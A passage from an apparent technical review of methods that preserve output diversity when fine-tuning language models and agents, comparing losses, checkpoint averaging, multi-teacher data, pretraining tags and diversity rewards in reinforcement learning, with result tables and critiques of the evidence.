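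With TOFU, as expected, the model solves more problems at least once, but slightly fewer of its attempts are correct. On GSM8K, GEM has the opposite effect, as a method that narrows a model would. GEM's effect evidently depends on the task and the model.

Klypa and Cherednichenko leave open whether their loss helps later reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues tested this for SED-SFT by fine-tuning two models on 20,000 maths examples with different losses and then training them all with GRPO. One of the losses was DFT, which weights each token by the model's confidence in it. Average accuracy over eight maths benchmarks was:

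| Loss used in SFT | Qwen 7B after SFT | Qwen 7B after GRPO | Llama 3B after SFT | Llama 3B after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3% | 56.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| GEM | 40.9% | 55.5% | 20.6% | 32.7% |
| DFT | 54.2% | 55.4% | 25.4% | 31.0% |
| SED-SFT | 42.3% | 57.2% | 22.0% | 37.7% |

DFT was best after SFT and worst after reinforcement learning for both models, so accuracy after SFT is a poor way to choose a starting point for reinforcement learning. SED-SFT ended above cross-entropy, by 1.20 points for the Qwen model and 2.06 points for the Llama model. GEM ended below cross-entropy for both models, even though it had made the Llama model's solutions to contest problems more varied, so variety alone was not enough to beat cross-entropy.

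The gain from SED-SFT is less secure than it looks in the table. For the Llama model, Chen and colleagues tried six settings of the rule that decides where the penalty applies, and 37.7% is the best score. The other five settings scored between 34.2% and 36.9%, two of them below cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues appear to have compared the settings on the same benchmarks they used for the final result, which would favour SED-SFT.

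### Averaging early and late checkpoints

As fine-tuning continues, pass@1 can keep rising while pass@k falls. Dang and colleagues combine the strengths of an early and a late checkpoint by averaging their weights,

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{early}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{late}},$$

where the early checkpoint usually comes from the end of the first pass through the data. The method adapts WiSE-FT, which averages a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version.

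Averaging the weights of the early and late checkpoints in suitable proportions produced a model with a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Picking one of the two checkpoints at random for each attempt would only give a pass@1 halfway between theirs. Averaging also made success rates more even across problems, without the loss of accuracy that comes with a higher sampling temperature.

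The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. With GRPO, it reached a higher pass@1 with less data than either the final checkpoint or an earlier one chosen for its high pass@4. Dang and colleagues also averaged the checkpoints from the third and fifth passes of a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which improved both pass@1 and pass@k on a maths contest.

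This is the easiest method to try because it needs no new data or training, only one extra saved checkpoint. But every test used maths problems, so none measured whether an averaged agent can keep the exact tool-call format it needs over dozens of turns.

### More solutions and more teachers

Another approach is to train on several solutions to each problem. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) reports that training on very different solutions to the same problem gives a higher pass@k than training on one solution per problem. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generate such solutions by rewriting existing ones with rules of algebra or logic. For example, a solution that computes $a(b+c)$ can become one that computes $ab+ac$. A solver checks each new version before a language model turns it back into prose.

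The experiments covered three models on school maths and logic puzzles. After GRPO, the models trained on rewritten solutions had the highest accuracy in all six comparisons, but their lead over the next-best method was often tiny. On school maths, the leads were 0.08, 0.09 and 1.15 percentage points, the smallest of which is about one question out of 1,319.

Liu and colleagues also varied the maximum number of solutions per problem for their smallest model:

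| Solutions per problem | Diversity score after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | 74.2% |
| 5 | 0.123 | 75.1% |
| 10 | 0.119 | 74.4% |
| 20 | 0.116 | 73.1% |

Both measures peak at a limit of five solutions, but the main results give 77.0% for what appears to be the same model and limit. That discrepancy is about as large as the whole range in the table, so the best number of solutions is uncertain. Rewriting $a(b+c)$ as $ab+ac$ is also a small change, more like issuing commands in a different order than choosing another repair.

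Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. They first varied the number of teachers while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. A four-billion-parameter student learned puzzles from either one teacher or twelve, then trained on other puzzles with reinforcement learning. Its pass@64 on held-out puzzles was about 18 points higher with twelve teachers. When the reinforcement learning used maths problems instead, pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 34.1% to 65.1% in one comparison.

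Variety alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large on a single attempt. A single teacher may be a poor match for the student, and using twelve makes it more likely that some are a good match. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of variety within one pool of correct solutions. They used simple rules to label the steps in each solution, then converted the frequency, position and order of those steps into a numerical fingerprint. They compared a training set of solutions with widely spread fingerprints to one of solutions with similar fingerprints.

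After the same reinforcement learning, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the varied set scored 16.9 points higher in pass@8 than one trained on near-identical solutions, on kinds of puzzle absent from SFT. Across all the test puzzles, it solved 1,133 that the other model missed, and the reverse happened on only 53. When a single teacher had written every solution, variety still raised average pass@8 on ten maths benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points. These comparisons exaggerate the practical benefit, because few developers would choose near-identical solutions. However, the varied selection also beat random selection on three public collections.

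Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied data leaves more problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail, which GRPO needs in order to learn. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of 64 maths problems, compared with 46.9% for the other model. The difference is only five problems, so this explanation is much less well supported than the final scores are.

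*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) reports a similar reversal on telecommunications problems. After SFT, a model trained on one teacher's solutions outscored a model trained on several teachers' solutions, 72.0% to 68.0% on one test and 59.0% to 42.0% on another. After reinforcement learning, the model with several teachers led 75.0% to 65.2% and 75.0% to 72.9%. The two datasets also differed in how their developers matched solutions to the source material, so the number of teachers may not explain the result.

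Some developers of software agents combine teachers. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses Claude and MiniMax 2.5, partly to get more varied actions. But researchers who compare agent teachers mostly try to find the best one. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), for example, compares four teachers one at a time, on tasks that all of them solved.

Adding a teacher can also do harm. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), students trained on trajectories from o3-mini learned to write out their reasoning but not to call tools, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and tool calls in separate turns. Joining those turns fixed the problem. Developers who mix teachers should therefore convert the trajectories to one format first, so that the student learns from differences in strategy rather than format.

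### Choosing a plan before writing

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) separate choosing what to write from writing it. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage, describing details such as its topic, location and characters, and train the model to predict both the tags and the text. During SFT, they keep the tags in the context but exclude them from the loss, so fine-tuning does not directly train the model's choice of tags. At test time, the model first samples tags and then writes a response that matches them.

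If $z$ stands for the tags and $x$ for the prompt, the aim is a model that produces response $y$ with probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z),$$

where $R$ comes from pretraining and $Q$ from fine-tuning.

Variety in stories was measured by the average entropy of features such as setting and genre. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary SFT reduced this entropy from 8.56 to 6.88, while the model with tags scored 8.30. The tags prevented about 85% of the drop, and accuracy on standard tests barely fell. The headline figure of 85% is the best of three results, since the same calculation gives 73% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 56% for the 1-billion-parameter model.

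The main obstacle is that the tags have to be part of pretraining, and most agent developers start from a model that someone else pretrained. When Springer and colleagues added the tags only during SFT, the one-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, closer to ordinary SFT (6.64) than to the full method (7.67). Useful tags for the library repair might be "wrapper" or "manual correction", but Springer and colleagues tested variety only in stories and open-ended chat. They suggest tagging proof strategies as future work.

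### Whether ordinary fine-tuning is enough

If developers have enough representative data, they may not need any of these methods. Cross-entropy is lowest when the student matches the data exactly, and more data from the target distribution corrected both models that were too narrow and models that were too varied. Springer and colleagues also found that, after ordinary SFT on sets of about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics, the variety of topics in the models' own stories followed the variety in the data. With representative data, a loss such as GEM would introduce an error. If the teacher used a repair 5% of the time, the student would use it too often.

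This argument is sound, but agent data rarely meets its condition. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes large-scale agent data as scarce, and its own collection of more than 200,000 trajectories comes from only two teachers. Filtering narrows the data further. When a task has several successful attempts, *Search More, Think Less* (2026) keeps only the shortest correct ones. A student may then train on only one route per task, even if the teacher used several.

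More data of this kind would not help. In Springer and colleagues' main experiments, adding examples from a narrow instruction dataset made ordinary SFT models less varied. Changing the loss helps only partly, because it can protect alternatives the student already had but cannot recover a teacher's strategy that filtering removed. Developers who still have the discarded successes should therefore restore some of them before changing the loss. Zhang and colleagues' results support that order, because changing only the data led to larger gains after reinforcement learning than Chen and colleagues found with SED-SFT.

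No experiment comparing these methods involves an agent working over many turns. The experiments on SED-SFT and checkpoint averaging use only maths. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured TOFU's effect on variety in writing, open-ended prompts and maths, while GEM also has results on chat and short programs.

### Rewarding different trajectories

In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained multi-turn agents with TJPO, a method used during reinforcement learning, after imitation. The developer first chooses what should vary and describes each attempt with a list of numbers. In ALFWorld, for example, the list can give the share of the agent's moves that go to each location.

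For each task, the agent makes eight attempts. Attempt $i$ earns a diversity credit equal to its average distance from the others,

$$c_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \|z_i - z_j\|,$$

where $z_i$ is its description and $G = 8$. The method standardises the credits within the group, multiplies them by a weight $\lambda$ and adds them to the usual learning signal. Giving all eight attempts the same bonus would have no effect, because the algorithm only compares attempts within a group.

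If seven attempts follow one route and the eighth follows another, with $\lambda = 0.3$ the eighth gets +0.79 and each of the others gets −0.11. When all eight succeed, GRPO alone would provide no signal, and the diversity credit encourages the less common solution. When all eight fail, it encourages the agent to fail in a different way, which may or may not lead to a solution.

The baseline was GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same environment state. In ALFWorld, rewarding a seven-billion-parameter agent for varying its locations raised the diversity score of its successful attempts from 0.086 to 0.132, while its success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. Rewarding varied types of action lowered the success rate more, to 86.8%. Discouraging repeated words during sampling hardly changed the variety of routes.

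Fu and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter vision-language model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Rewarding varied sequences of directions raised the direction diversity score from 0.015 to 0.068, with a success rate of 84.3%. Rewarding varied positions on the board raised the position diversity score from 0.009 to 0.052, with a success rate of 80.6%.

To test whether the variety was useful, they chose 15 ALFWorld tasks in which the agent could find a suitable object in either of two kinds of location. They then either told the agent to avoid one kind or made that kind unavailable without warning.

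| | GiGPO | TJPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Instructed to avoid a location | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Location unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The last two rows each cover 240 attempts per agent, so the gains are 20 and 18 extra successes. These gains are quite uncertain because there were only 15 tasks and one training run per method.

The gain when a location is unavailable probably reflects better recovery. Fu and colleagues blocked each of the two kinds of location in turn, so an agent would run into the block in half of the tests whether it always used the same kind or alternated. If each attempt depends on one of the two locations, the table implies that GiGPO's agent succeeded in about 57% of the attempts that met a block, and TJPO's in about 73%. Practising several routes may therefore also have helped TJPO's agent in unfamiliar states, which would link mode collapse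 to covariate shift.

The experiment does not show that TJPO can restore variety lost in imitation, because both agents started from general instruction-tuned models and not from students cloned from a teacher. TJPO can reward only what the agent tries, so if cloning has reduced the manual correction to one attempt in a thousand, it will appear in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts. Software tasks would also need a description that captures the choice of repair. If the description were the set of files an agent opens, the agent could earn the credit by opening irrelevant files while still writing the same wrapper every time.
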